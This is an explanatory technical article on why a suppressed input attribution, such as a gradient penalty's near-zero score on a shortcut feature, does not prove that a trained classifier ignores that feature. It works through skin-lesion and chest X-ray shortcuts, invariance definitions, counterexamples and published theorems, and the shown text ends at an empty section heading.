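# Why a suppressed input attribution does not prove a model ignores the feature

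## What is an attribution penalty, and what is it taken to show?

An attribution penalty is a term that developers add to a neural network's training loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) to discourage the network from using some part of its input. An attribution is a score for how much one input feature matters to one prediction, and the penalty raises the loss as the unwanted feature's score grows. When training ends with that score close to zero, developers often conclude that the network now ignores the feature, but the network may still use it.

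Skin-cancer classification is a typical use of attribution penalties. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a public collection of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images of skin lesions. About half of the benign images also show a brightly coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore classify many images correctly by labelling every image with a patch as benign. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary network was 96.5% accurate on benign images with a patch and 55.9% accurate on those without one. Part of that gap may arise because the images with patches tend to be at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify anyway.

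The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The lesion is the core feature, the one the model is meant to use to solve the task.

Hospital tags on chest X-rays raise the same problem. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, and the tokens look different at different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Their pneumonia classifier reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it.) Because pneumonia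 was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images, ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of the images from those two sources, and its heatmaps highlighted the token. Those heatmaps did not show that the pneumonia classifier used the token, and the classifier had other clues available. In a sample of the NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

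### Features, logits and attributions

A feature here is one component of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, or a group of components such as all the pixels of a patch. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a skin classifier receives only two numbers: $x_1$, the regularity of the lesion's border, and $x_2$, the colour strength of the patch. From these it computes a logit for each class, a raw score that it then turns into a probability. Let the logit for "benign" be $z = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the logit for "malignant" be 0. For an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ the benign logit is 2, and the probability of "benign" is

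$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.881.$$

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of a model output with respect to a feature at one particular input. For the patch in this image it is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2} = 2x_2 = 2.$$

Making the patch colour slightly stronger would raise the logit at a rate of 2 per unit. This rate describes the function only very close to the image.

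Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a score with a longer reach, because a function can rise and then flatten out, leaving a zero gradient at the very input that someone wants to explain. Their integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$. For a model output $F$ and feature $i$,

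$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the patch receives $(1-0)\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$. The border also receives 1, so the two scores sum to 2, which equals the increase in the logit from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. For image models, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

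### The loss of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the input gradient into training. Their method needs a mask, an annotation that marks which features of an example are irrelevant. They write it as a matrix $A$, in which $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. In the skin images the mask would cover the pixels of the patch. With $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class $k$ of example $n$ and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for the predicted probability and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss is

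$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the image above is benign, it contributes $-\log 0.881 \approx 0.127$.

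The middle term is the attribution penalty. For every masked feature, it squares the derivative of the log-probabilities summed over the classes. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because these performed best in practice, and summed over classes because the results were slightly more stable. With two classes, the derivative is $(1-2p)$ times the slope of the difference between the logits, so it is also zero when $p$ is one half. For the patch in the example, it is $(1 - 1.762) \times 2 \approx -1.52$, and its square is 2.32. At $\lambda_1 = 1000$, the weight that Ross and colleagues used in most experiments, this one image would add about 2,320 to the loss, so training would flatten the slope quickly. If the predicted probability stayed the same, the penalty would equal the cross-entropy once the slope had fallen from 2 to about 0.015.

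The last term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small in general. Its coefficient $\lambda_2$ was 0.0001.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant features rather than reward large gradients on relevant ones. They reasoned that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and that nobody knows in advance how large the right gradient is. This choice affects what a successful penalty can show, because the loss does not specify what the network should use in place of the patch.

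They also left the patch in the image. Deleting the masked pixels, or forbidding any dependence on them, would put too much trust in masks that people may have drawn imprecisely, so they chose to "softly penalize their use". Under a soft penalty, a network can still use the feature a little if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. The strength of the penalty is also hard to tune. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, high accuracy may only reflect its use. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. If $\lambda_1$ is far larger than that, the cross-entropy has little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

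Later methods keep this structure but change the score. Rieger and colleagues penalise a quantity from contextual decomposition, a technique that splits each logit into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder. Others use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) calls this strategy explanation regularization. A more recent term, explanation-guided learning, also covers methods that use the masks to alter the training images.

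### Decoy-MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy-MNIST, a dataset they made for the purpose. They started with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and added a grey swatch, four pixels by four, to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the swatch identifies the digit. It is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so every 3 has a swatch of shade 180. In the test images, the shade is random.

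The network was small even for 2017, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it reached 96% test accuracy. On Decoy-MNIST it reached 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When Ross and colleagues masked the swatches and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to the plain MNIST level. Rieger and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a convolutional network and found 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

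A second dataset gave a similar result. Ross and colleagues added four measurements of iris flowers to unrelated breast-cancer records so that either part predicted the label. An unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, while a network with a penalty on those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

These are real successes, and in both cases the evidence is a change in behaviour. The experimenters altered the shortcut at test time and measured accuracy. If the gradients had vanished but the model still depended on the shortcut, the randomised swatches would probably have revealed it. A developer who looks only at the gradients has no way to detect that dependence.

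Decoy-MNIST is also an easy setting for the method, since the swatch never overlaps the digit and the mask covers it completely. In ColorMNIST, the digit's own colour reveals the label in training, and the colours are inverted at test time. Rieger and colleagues found 0.2% accuracy on ColorMNIST both without a penalty and with the gradient penalty.

### From a small score to an ignored feature

The inference at issue is that a model ignores a feature if the feature's penalised attribution is near zero. Ross and colleagues write more carefully that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should bring the behaviour closer to what experts know. Rieger and colleagues likewise assume "a truthful explanation method". Researchers tend to omit this condition once they have a heatmap to look at. Below heatmaps in which the patch has gone dark, Rieger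 and colleagues write that their penalised network "correctly captures that the patch is not relevant for classification". They had some support beyond the penalised score, because the heatmaps came from a different attribution method and accuracy had also risen slightly.

If a function does not depend on a feature, its input gradient and integrated gradients for that feature are zero everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues list this among the properties that any attribution should have. A large score is therefore good evidence of dependence. Concluding that a model ignores a feature because the feature's score is zero at some inputs relies on the converse, which does not follow from this property.

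Recent measurements give a practical reason for doubt, because attribution maps improved much more than the models' behaviour did. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trained image classifiers on data with artificial shortcuts and compared several ways of using masks. Objectives that act on the attributions increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut stopped predicting the label. Using the masks to alter the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

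Developers rely on the inference when they report that a training method worked. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) presents a training method for predicting outcomes from tabular data. Alongside test scores, the paper cites a ranking of feature importances as evidence that the method suppresses spurious features. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* uses masks to steer a classifier's heatmaps and reports better-concentrated attention as a result, along with test performance.

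Auditors mostly use attributions to inspect a model after training. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes how they can cluster a vision model's heatmaps to find recurring shortcuts. In regulated fields, according to *AGOP-IxG* (2026), attributions increasingly serve as the "explainability layer" of automated decisions, and people use them to contest a refusal or check for unfairness. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute in Basel published *Managing explanations*, a paper on how regulators can deal with opaque AI models. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF then advised banks to include tests with SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, in their independent reviews.

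Such tests are fragile even on ordinary models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a lending audit in which postcode ranks as the third most important feature, but might rank eighth if the developer retrained the same model from a different random seed. An attribution penalty adds a further problem if the auditor reads the penalised score or a closely related one, since a low value may reflect only that training pushed the score down directly.

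The inference can fail in four ways. First, the penalty acts only at the training examples, and Heo and colleagues point out that small gradients there need not make the output insensitive to the feature over the whole input space. Second, a score can be small because of what it measures. A gradient, for example, is zero where the function is flat, even if the feature has already raised the output. Third, other inputs may carry the same information, so the feature can still influence the output through them while its own score stays low. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this correlation laundering. Fourth, the loss does not fix the output for inputs unlike the training data, where the feature may take values that no training example contained.

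## What would it mean for a model to ignore a feature?

Saying that a model ignores a feature can mean four different things. The output may stay the same however the feature's input value changes. It may stay the same only when the inputs are realistic. It may not depend on the real-world property that the feature records, whether that property reaches the model through this input or others. Or the model's hidden layers may carry no information about that property. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so a developer who takes a score of zero to mean that the model ignores a feature needs to say which meaning they intend.

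### Coordinate invariance

A model $f$ is coordinate-invariant to input $j$ if

$$f(x_j, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x_j', x_{\text{rest}})$$

for every pair of values $x_j$ and $x_j'$ and every setting of the other inputs. The skin classifier with the logit $z = x_1 + x_2^2$ fails this for the patch $x_2$, and a classifier with $z = x_1$ satisfies it. Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, use the same definition for learning causal graphs from data. They point out one simple way for a network to satisfy it, which is for all the first-layer weights on that input to be zero.

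The definition covers every value of the feature, so comparing two values is not enough to test it. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that guesses age from a photograph of a young person with brown hair. As an editor turns the hair grey, the guess may rise, but it may fall again once the hair is fully white, because some young people bleach their hair. Someone who compared only brown with white would miss the effect.

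Coordinate invariance has an exact link to the input gradient. Hold the other inputs fixed, let $x_2$ run along an unbroken line of values, and write $g(t)$ for the output at $x_2 = t$. If $g$ is constant, its slope is zero at every point. Conversely, suppose that the slope is zero at every point. For any two values $s < t$ on the line, the mean value theorem gives a point $c$ between them with

$$g(t) - g(s) = g'(c)\,(t - s) = 0,$$

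so the output is the same at both. UC Riverside's *Functions with vanishing partial derivatives*, a short teaching note, extends the argument to functions whose partial derivatives all vanish. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, prove the version that matters here: an output of a continuously differentiable function does not depend on an input if and only if the corresponding partial derivative is zero at every possible input. Many networks have kinks where no slope exists, because they use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$. Their output is still continuous and made of straight pieces, so the argument applies to each piece in turn.

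The word "every" carries the whole result. Suppose the training images contain only the patch strengths 0 and 1, and the patch contributes

$$g(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3, \qquad g'(t) = 30\,t^2(1-t)^2$$

to the logit. The slope is zero at both training values, yet the contribution rises from 0 to 1 between them. A longer list of training values $t_1, \dots, t_n$ makes no difference. A function with slope $(t-t_1)^2 \cdots (t-t_n)^2$ is flat at each value on the list and rises everywhere else. Zero gradients at finitely many points therefore settle nothing about the values between them.

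### The dummy axiom works in one direction

Sundararajan and colleagues use the name Sensitivity(b) for the rule that an unused feature always gets a score of zero. Others call it the dummy axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) requires a zero score whenever the partial derivative with respect to the feature is zero everywhere. The two versions agree by the line argument. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because an unused feature's partial derivative is zero at every point along their path.

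*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such rules, lists six axioms for methods like integrated gradients, and the converse is not one of them. The nearest is Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Real inputs usually differ from the baseline in many features, so the rule usually does not apply.

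A feature can get an attribution score of zero even when changing it would change the output. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so the slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero. Integrated gradients therefore give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. But if $x_2$ drops from 3 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the output drops from 1 to 0.

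Adding a better axiom would not easily fix this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete, as defined earlier, and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For any such method, and for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, models can have identical scores even though their outputs respond in arbitrarily different ways when the feature changes near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a case where the mistaken inference mattered in practice. Researchers studying clinical trials had taken near-zero Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates) to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival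 benefit.

### Invariance over realistic inputs

Coordinate invariance may ask for too much. A patch strength of 50 might correspond to no photograph that anyone could take, and a developer may not care what the model does with it. A weaker condition is that the output is the same for any two realistic inputs that differ only in the feature. If real patches have strengths between 0 and 1, a classifier with

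$$z = x_1 + \max(0,\, x_2 - 1)$$

meets the weaker condition and fails the stronger one.

Under this restriction, the line argument holds only if the whole line between the two values is realistic. *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* (Rosasco, Villa and colleagues, 2012), which selects variables by the size of their derivatives, gives a case where it is not. The data fill two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the output is −1 on the left interval and +1 on the right. The derivative is zero at every realistic input, yet the variable completely determines the output.

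Rosasco and colleagues add that for a continuously differentiable function the problem disappears when the data form one connected region. This is true for a function of one variable but not of several. For example, realistic inputs could form a U, with patch strength running from left to right and border regularity running upwards. The output could be 0 along the bottom and in the left arm, and rise smoothly with height in the right arm. No small sideways step inside the U would change the output, but inputs at the same height in different arms would give different outputs even though they differ only in patch strength.

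The weaker condition can also hold trivially. If two features are always equal, no two realistic inputs differ in only one of them, so every model meets the condition for either feature, even a model that uses only that feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses such a pair to criticise a common way of computing Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

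In their example both inputs are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. It is coordinate-invariant to $x_2$. Consider the input $(1,1)$:

- The observational version treats $x_2 = 1$ as evidence about $x_1$. If $x_2$ becomes known first, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. If it becomes known second, nothing changes. The unused input gets a score of 1/4.
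- The interventional version sets $x_2$ to 1 and lets $x_1$ vary as before. The expected output does not move in either order, and $x_2$ gets 0.

The observational version would give the same scores to the model $f = x_2$, because it evaluates a model only at inputs that occur, and the two models are identical there. It therefore cannot show which of the two inputs a model uses. The interventional version can, but only by evaluating the model at combinations such as $(1,0)$ that never occur.

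Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice depends on the purpose. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They found the interventional scores far more useful for applicants who want to know what to change to get a loan. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational scores identified more of those 40 genes.

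*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. But whether a model ignores an input is a question about the model, and a score that can be positive for an input the model never reads does not measure that. The interventional score satisfies the dummy axiom, so it gives such an input zero. As with any other score, though, a zero does not prove that the model ignores the input.

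### Counterfactual invariance

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the numbers that enter an algorithm from the features of the object those numbers describe. The difference matters when a feature affects several inputs. Suppose a coloured patch also tints the skin around it, and a third input, $x_3 = s + x_2$, measures the redness of that skin, where $s$ is its natural redness. A classifier with $z = x_1 + x_3$ does not use $x_2$ directly, so its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero at every input. But if a nurse removes a patch of strength 1 before taking the photograph, $x_3$ and the logit both fall by 1, because the tint is a proxy for the patch.

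Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a condition that this classifier fails. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the whole input that would have resulted had $Z$ been $z$, with all else fixed. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except perhaps in cases of probability zero. $Z$ need not be an input at all. One of their examples is a program that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. If "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!" and the prediction changes, the program is not invariant to sentiment.

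A model can also satisfy this condition but fail coordinate invariance. The classifier $z = x_1 + x_3 - x_2$ has a gradient of −1 with respect to the patch input $x_2$ at every input. Since $x_3 - x_2 = s$, the subtraction removes the tint exactly, so a real patch has no effect on the output. An attribution penalty on $x_2$ would discourage the subtraction. If the model still used $x_3$ without it, the output would depend on the patch.

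*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the same reversal in car insurance. In its scenario, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves race out and prices by car colour overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, pricing by both race and car colour is equivalent to pricing by aggressiveness itself, so the price no longer depends on race.

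Such exact cancellation is rare, at least when all variables are discrete. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that in almost all discrete causal models, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it uses no variables that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects every input, the function must therefore be constant. In an exception the paper gives, one input is 0 or 1 when $Z = 0$ and 2 or 3 when $Z = 1$, with a separate coin toss deciding between the two numbers. A function that checks only whether the number is even ignores $Z$, although the input reveals $Z$ completely.

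Ordinary data cannot confirm counterfactual invariance because it contains only one version of each review. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show. The model's predictions must be independent of $Z$, either overall or among examples with the same label, depending on how the data arose. A model can show these patterns without being counterfactually invariant.

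To measure the remaining gap, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews according to a random $Z$, which created a feature they could reverse. When they penalised the model's dependence on $Z$ among reviews with the same score, reversing the alteration changed the predicted label in only 1.4% of cases. When they penalised overall dependence, which did not suit these data, the label still changed in at least 2.8% of cases and accuracy fell substantially.

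Counterfactual invariance also permits some correlation with the feature. Suppose the skin images with patches are smaller in scale because of a photographer's habits and not because of the patches. A classifier can then use scale and remain invariant to the patch, while its outputs still differ on average between images with and without one. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues similarly that treating a person as they would have been treated in a different group neither implies nor follows from equal distributions of predictions across groups.

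### Absence from the hidden layers

The remaining meaning is that a hidden layer carries no information about the feature, so its activations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. No classifier trained on those activations could then predict the feature better than a guess made without them. Veitch and colleagues mention work with a related goal, which trains networks so that a layer's activations have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or among examples with the same label.

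Only the label-by-label version is reasonable for the skin images. No malignant image shows a patch, so any layer that separates malignant from benign lesions also carries some information about patches.

Even in that version, the feature can be present in the hidden layers when the other conditions hold, and its absence there does not guarantee that they hold. Take a network with two hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output $z = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$. The patch does not affect the border, so the output is invariant in all three earlier senses. The second hidden unit still encodes the patch exactly, so a probe could decode it perfectly.

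For the opposite case, let the patch be either absent ($x_2 = 0$) or present ($x_2 = 1$), and let another input $u$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the patch and the label. A hidden unit computes $h = (x_2 - u)^2$, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. With or without a patch, $h$ is 1 half the time, so nobody can tell from $h$ whether the image has one. Yet if the network outputs $h$, adding or removing the patch changes the output every time. Fawkes and Evans use the same construction to show that statistical independence places no limit on how often an output would change.

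## Can the gradient be zero at every training example while the feature decides the output?

Yes, and a function even simpler than the earlier polynomial is enough to show it. Suppose again that every training image has a patch strength of 0 or 1, and that the skin classifier computes its logit for "benign" from the patch alone:

$$z = 6\,g(x_2) - 3, \qquad g(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3 .$$

The function $g$ is called smoothstep. It rises from 0 to 1, and its slope $g'(t) = 6t(1-t)$ is zero at both ends. Adding a patch raises the logit from −3 to 3, which raises the probability of "benign" from about 0.05 to about 0.95.

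| Patch strength | Logit | Probability of "benign" | Gradient of the logit | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.06 | 0.113 | 6.75 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.06 | 0.887 | 6.75 | 27.3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez for one image, before multiplication by $\lambda_1$. It is exactly zero at both training values, so raising $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to a million changes nothing. One training image with a patch of strength 0.25 would add about 27,300 to the loss at $\lambda_1 = 1000$. An image with a patch of strength 0.5 would add nothing, even though the logit is steepest there. The factor $(1-2p)$ in their formula is zero when the probability is one half.

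The cross-entropy does not discourage this solution either. If every image with a patch is benign and every image without one is malignant, the cross-entropy is about 0.049 per image. Replacing the 6 and the 3 with 20 and 10 makes the model depend on the patch even more and lowers the cross-entropy below 0.0001, while the penalty stays at zero.

Integrated gradients do detect the dependence. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the patch receives

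$$(1-0)\int_0^1 36\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 6,$$

which is the whole change in the logit. The example that Sundararajan and colleagues give of a function that flattens out, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, is easier to catch. It is flat at the input $x = 2$ but has a gradient of 1 at the baseline $x = 0$, so a penalty on training examples at both places would detect the slope. The smoothstep is flat at both its input and its baseline. A developer could penalise integrated gradients instead, although accuracy stayed low when Heo and colleagues tried this on their own version of Decoy-MNIST.

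An ordinary ReLU network can do the same with two hidden units:

$$z = 12\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.25) - 12\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.75) - 3 .$$

Both units are off at $x_2 = 0$, and both are on at $x_2 = 1$, where their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero at each end while the logit again goes from −3 to 3. If the network splits the factor of 12 evenly between its two layers, the squares of all its weights and biases add up to 64.5. With Ross and colleagues' weight-decay coefficient of 0.0001, that adds about 0.006 to the loss, less than the cross-entropy of a single image.

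### How far a flat point reaches

Hold the other inputs fixed and write $f$ for the logit as a function of the shortcut alone. If the shortcut moves from $x_2$ to $x_2 + d$, then

$$|f(x_2 + d) - f(x_2)| \;\le\; d \cdot \max_{0 \le s \le d} |f'(x_2 + s)| .$$

The output changes by at most the distance moved times the largest gradient along the path. In the smoothstep example, the distance is 1 and the largest gradient is 9, so the bound is 9 and the actual change is 6. An attribution penalty constrains only the gradient at the start of the path, $s = 0$.

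The gradient at the start limits the gradients further along only if the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is limited. If the gradient starts at zero and the curvature never exceeds $B$, the gradient after a distance $s$ is at most $Bs$, so the total change over a distance $d$ is at most $Bd^2/2$. If the gradient is also zero at the far end, the limit falls to $Bd^2/4$. A logit that changes by 6 over a distance of 1, with zero gradient at both ends, must therefore have a curvature of at least 24 somewhere, and the smoothstep's curvature reaches 36.

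The limit shrinks with the square of the distance between training values, so the penalty works better when those values are close together. In Decoy-MNIST the ten swatch shades are 25 grey levels apart, about a tenth of the full range. To change a logit by 6 between neighbouring shades while staying flat at both, a network would need roughly a hundred times as much curvature as it would across the full range. This may partly explain why the penalty worked so well there. The gap is much wider for a patch or a hospital token that is either present or absent.

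Without a limit on curvature, even a long list of training values settles nothing, and the logit can stay almost linear in the patch:

$$z = 6x_2 - 3 - \frac{6}{200\pi}\sin(200\pi x_2).$$

This logit has zero gradient at every multiple of 0.01, but it stays within 0.01 of the line $6x_2 - 3$.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, compare all the functions that could be the model and give the observed prediction at one input with the subset that also have the observed gradient there. They call the gradient informative if the subset is less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. They prove that the gradient is never informative for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles, or for the set of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. Limiting the size of the gradients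 does not change this, but adding a limit on how quickly they change makes the gradient informative. A developer can also supply the missing information by guaranteeing that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input.

Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) explain the problem using a Taylor expansion, which approximates the output near a training example by a gradient term plus a curvature term. The penalty of Ross and colleagues shrinks only the gradient term. Ghitu and colleagues report that even in small convolutional networks trained without regularisation, the gradient can change enormously within a tiny distance. They therefore propose penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example, which is the quantity the bound above requires.

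### The theorems of Heo, Piratla, Wicker and Weller

Heo and colleagues asked what a model learns when its gradients must be zero at the training points. Their setting is a regression task with two inputs, of which the second, $x_2$, is the shortcut. For the model they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that training data narrow down. Before any data arrive, the outputs at two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ have the correlation

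$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2} - \frac{(x_2-\tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\Big).$$

The length scales $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set how far an input must move before the output can change much, so a long length scale means a smooth function. Heo and colleagues give $1/\theta_i^2$ a Gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ makes smooth functions likely.

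A Gaussian process suits the question because it can learn from gradients as well as from labels. Taking a derivative is a linear operation, so the statement "the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero here" can enter the calculation as one more observation. Heo and colleagues add it at every training point, which corresponds to an attribution penalty that has succeeded perfectly. In Theorem 1 they then derive, for a move of the shortcut by $\delta$,

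$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta(\cdot)$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The output changes by at least an amount proportional to $\delta$ and to $\alpha/\beta$. To make that amount small, a developer has to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, so only strong smoothing extends the constraint from the training points to the whole input space.

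Smoothing each input separately would avoid side effects, since a developer could give the shortcut a long length scale and leave the core feature alone. Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such setting. Weight decay smooths the function in every direction.

Theorem 1 identifies the mechanism, but it does not prove that every insufficiently smoothed model uses the shortcut. It bounds the signed difference from below, so it gives no information when the bound is negative. The $\Theta$ also leaves out factors that depend on the labels. For example, if every training label is zero, the model's average prediction is zero everywhere, and moving the shortcut changes nothing at any $\alpha/\beta$. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to every training point, and it averages over the length scales while holding fixed a matrix that depends on them.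 The curvature bound confirms the mechanism without these assumptions.

Theorem 2 concerns a different kind of training. Instead of penalising the gradient, the developer changes the masked features of each training example and trains the model to give the right label anyway. Heo and colleagues call an input covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. They define $C$ as the greatest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any input to the nearest covered one. Their result is

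$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest output and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest distance along $x_2$ from an input to its nearest training point. The proof multiplies a bound on the slope by $C$, and doubles the result because both ends of the move may lie that far from a covered input. If training covers the range of the shortcut densely, $C$ is small, and the output can change little even when $\alpha/\beta$ is not.

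This argument also has gaps. It assumes the outputs at covered inputs are equal, but a low loss only makes them close. Its bound on the slope also requires the training points' contributions to the output to have the same sign. In practice, $C$ is small only if training has dealt with the changes that matter most, and those changes are harder to find when more pixels are masked.

### A boundary that is vertical only at the training points

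Gaussian processes are not neural networks, so Heo and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is the core feature and the vertical coordinate is the shortcut. If a classifier ignores the shortcut, moving a point up or down never changes its class, so the decision boundary is vertical.

With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved in between, so a point could cross it by moving only up or down. Raising the weight-decay coefficient to 1 straightened the boundary. Training with interval bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for the output over a range of inputs, produced a nearly vertical boundary without any weight decay.

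The evidence is a picture of one small dataset, but it shows that gradient descent found a function that is flat only where someone checks it. This answers the objection that the smoothstep example may look contrived and that gradient descent might never find such a function.

Heo and colleagues also analyze two-layer ReLU networks, again with zero gradients on the shortcut features at every training example. They conclude that the output changes in proportion to the size of the move and to the sum of the squared weights. But the last step of the proof gives only an upper limit on the change, which is small when the weights are small, so it doesn't show that large weights cause a large change.

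### Smooth models and the price of smoothing

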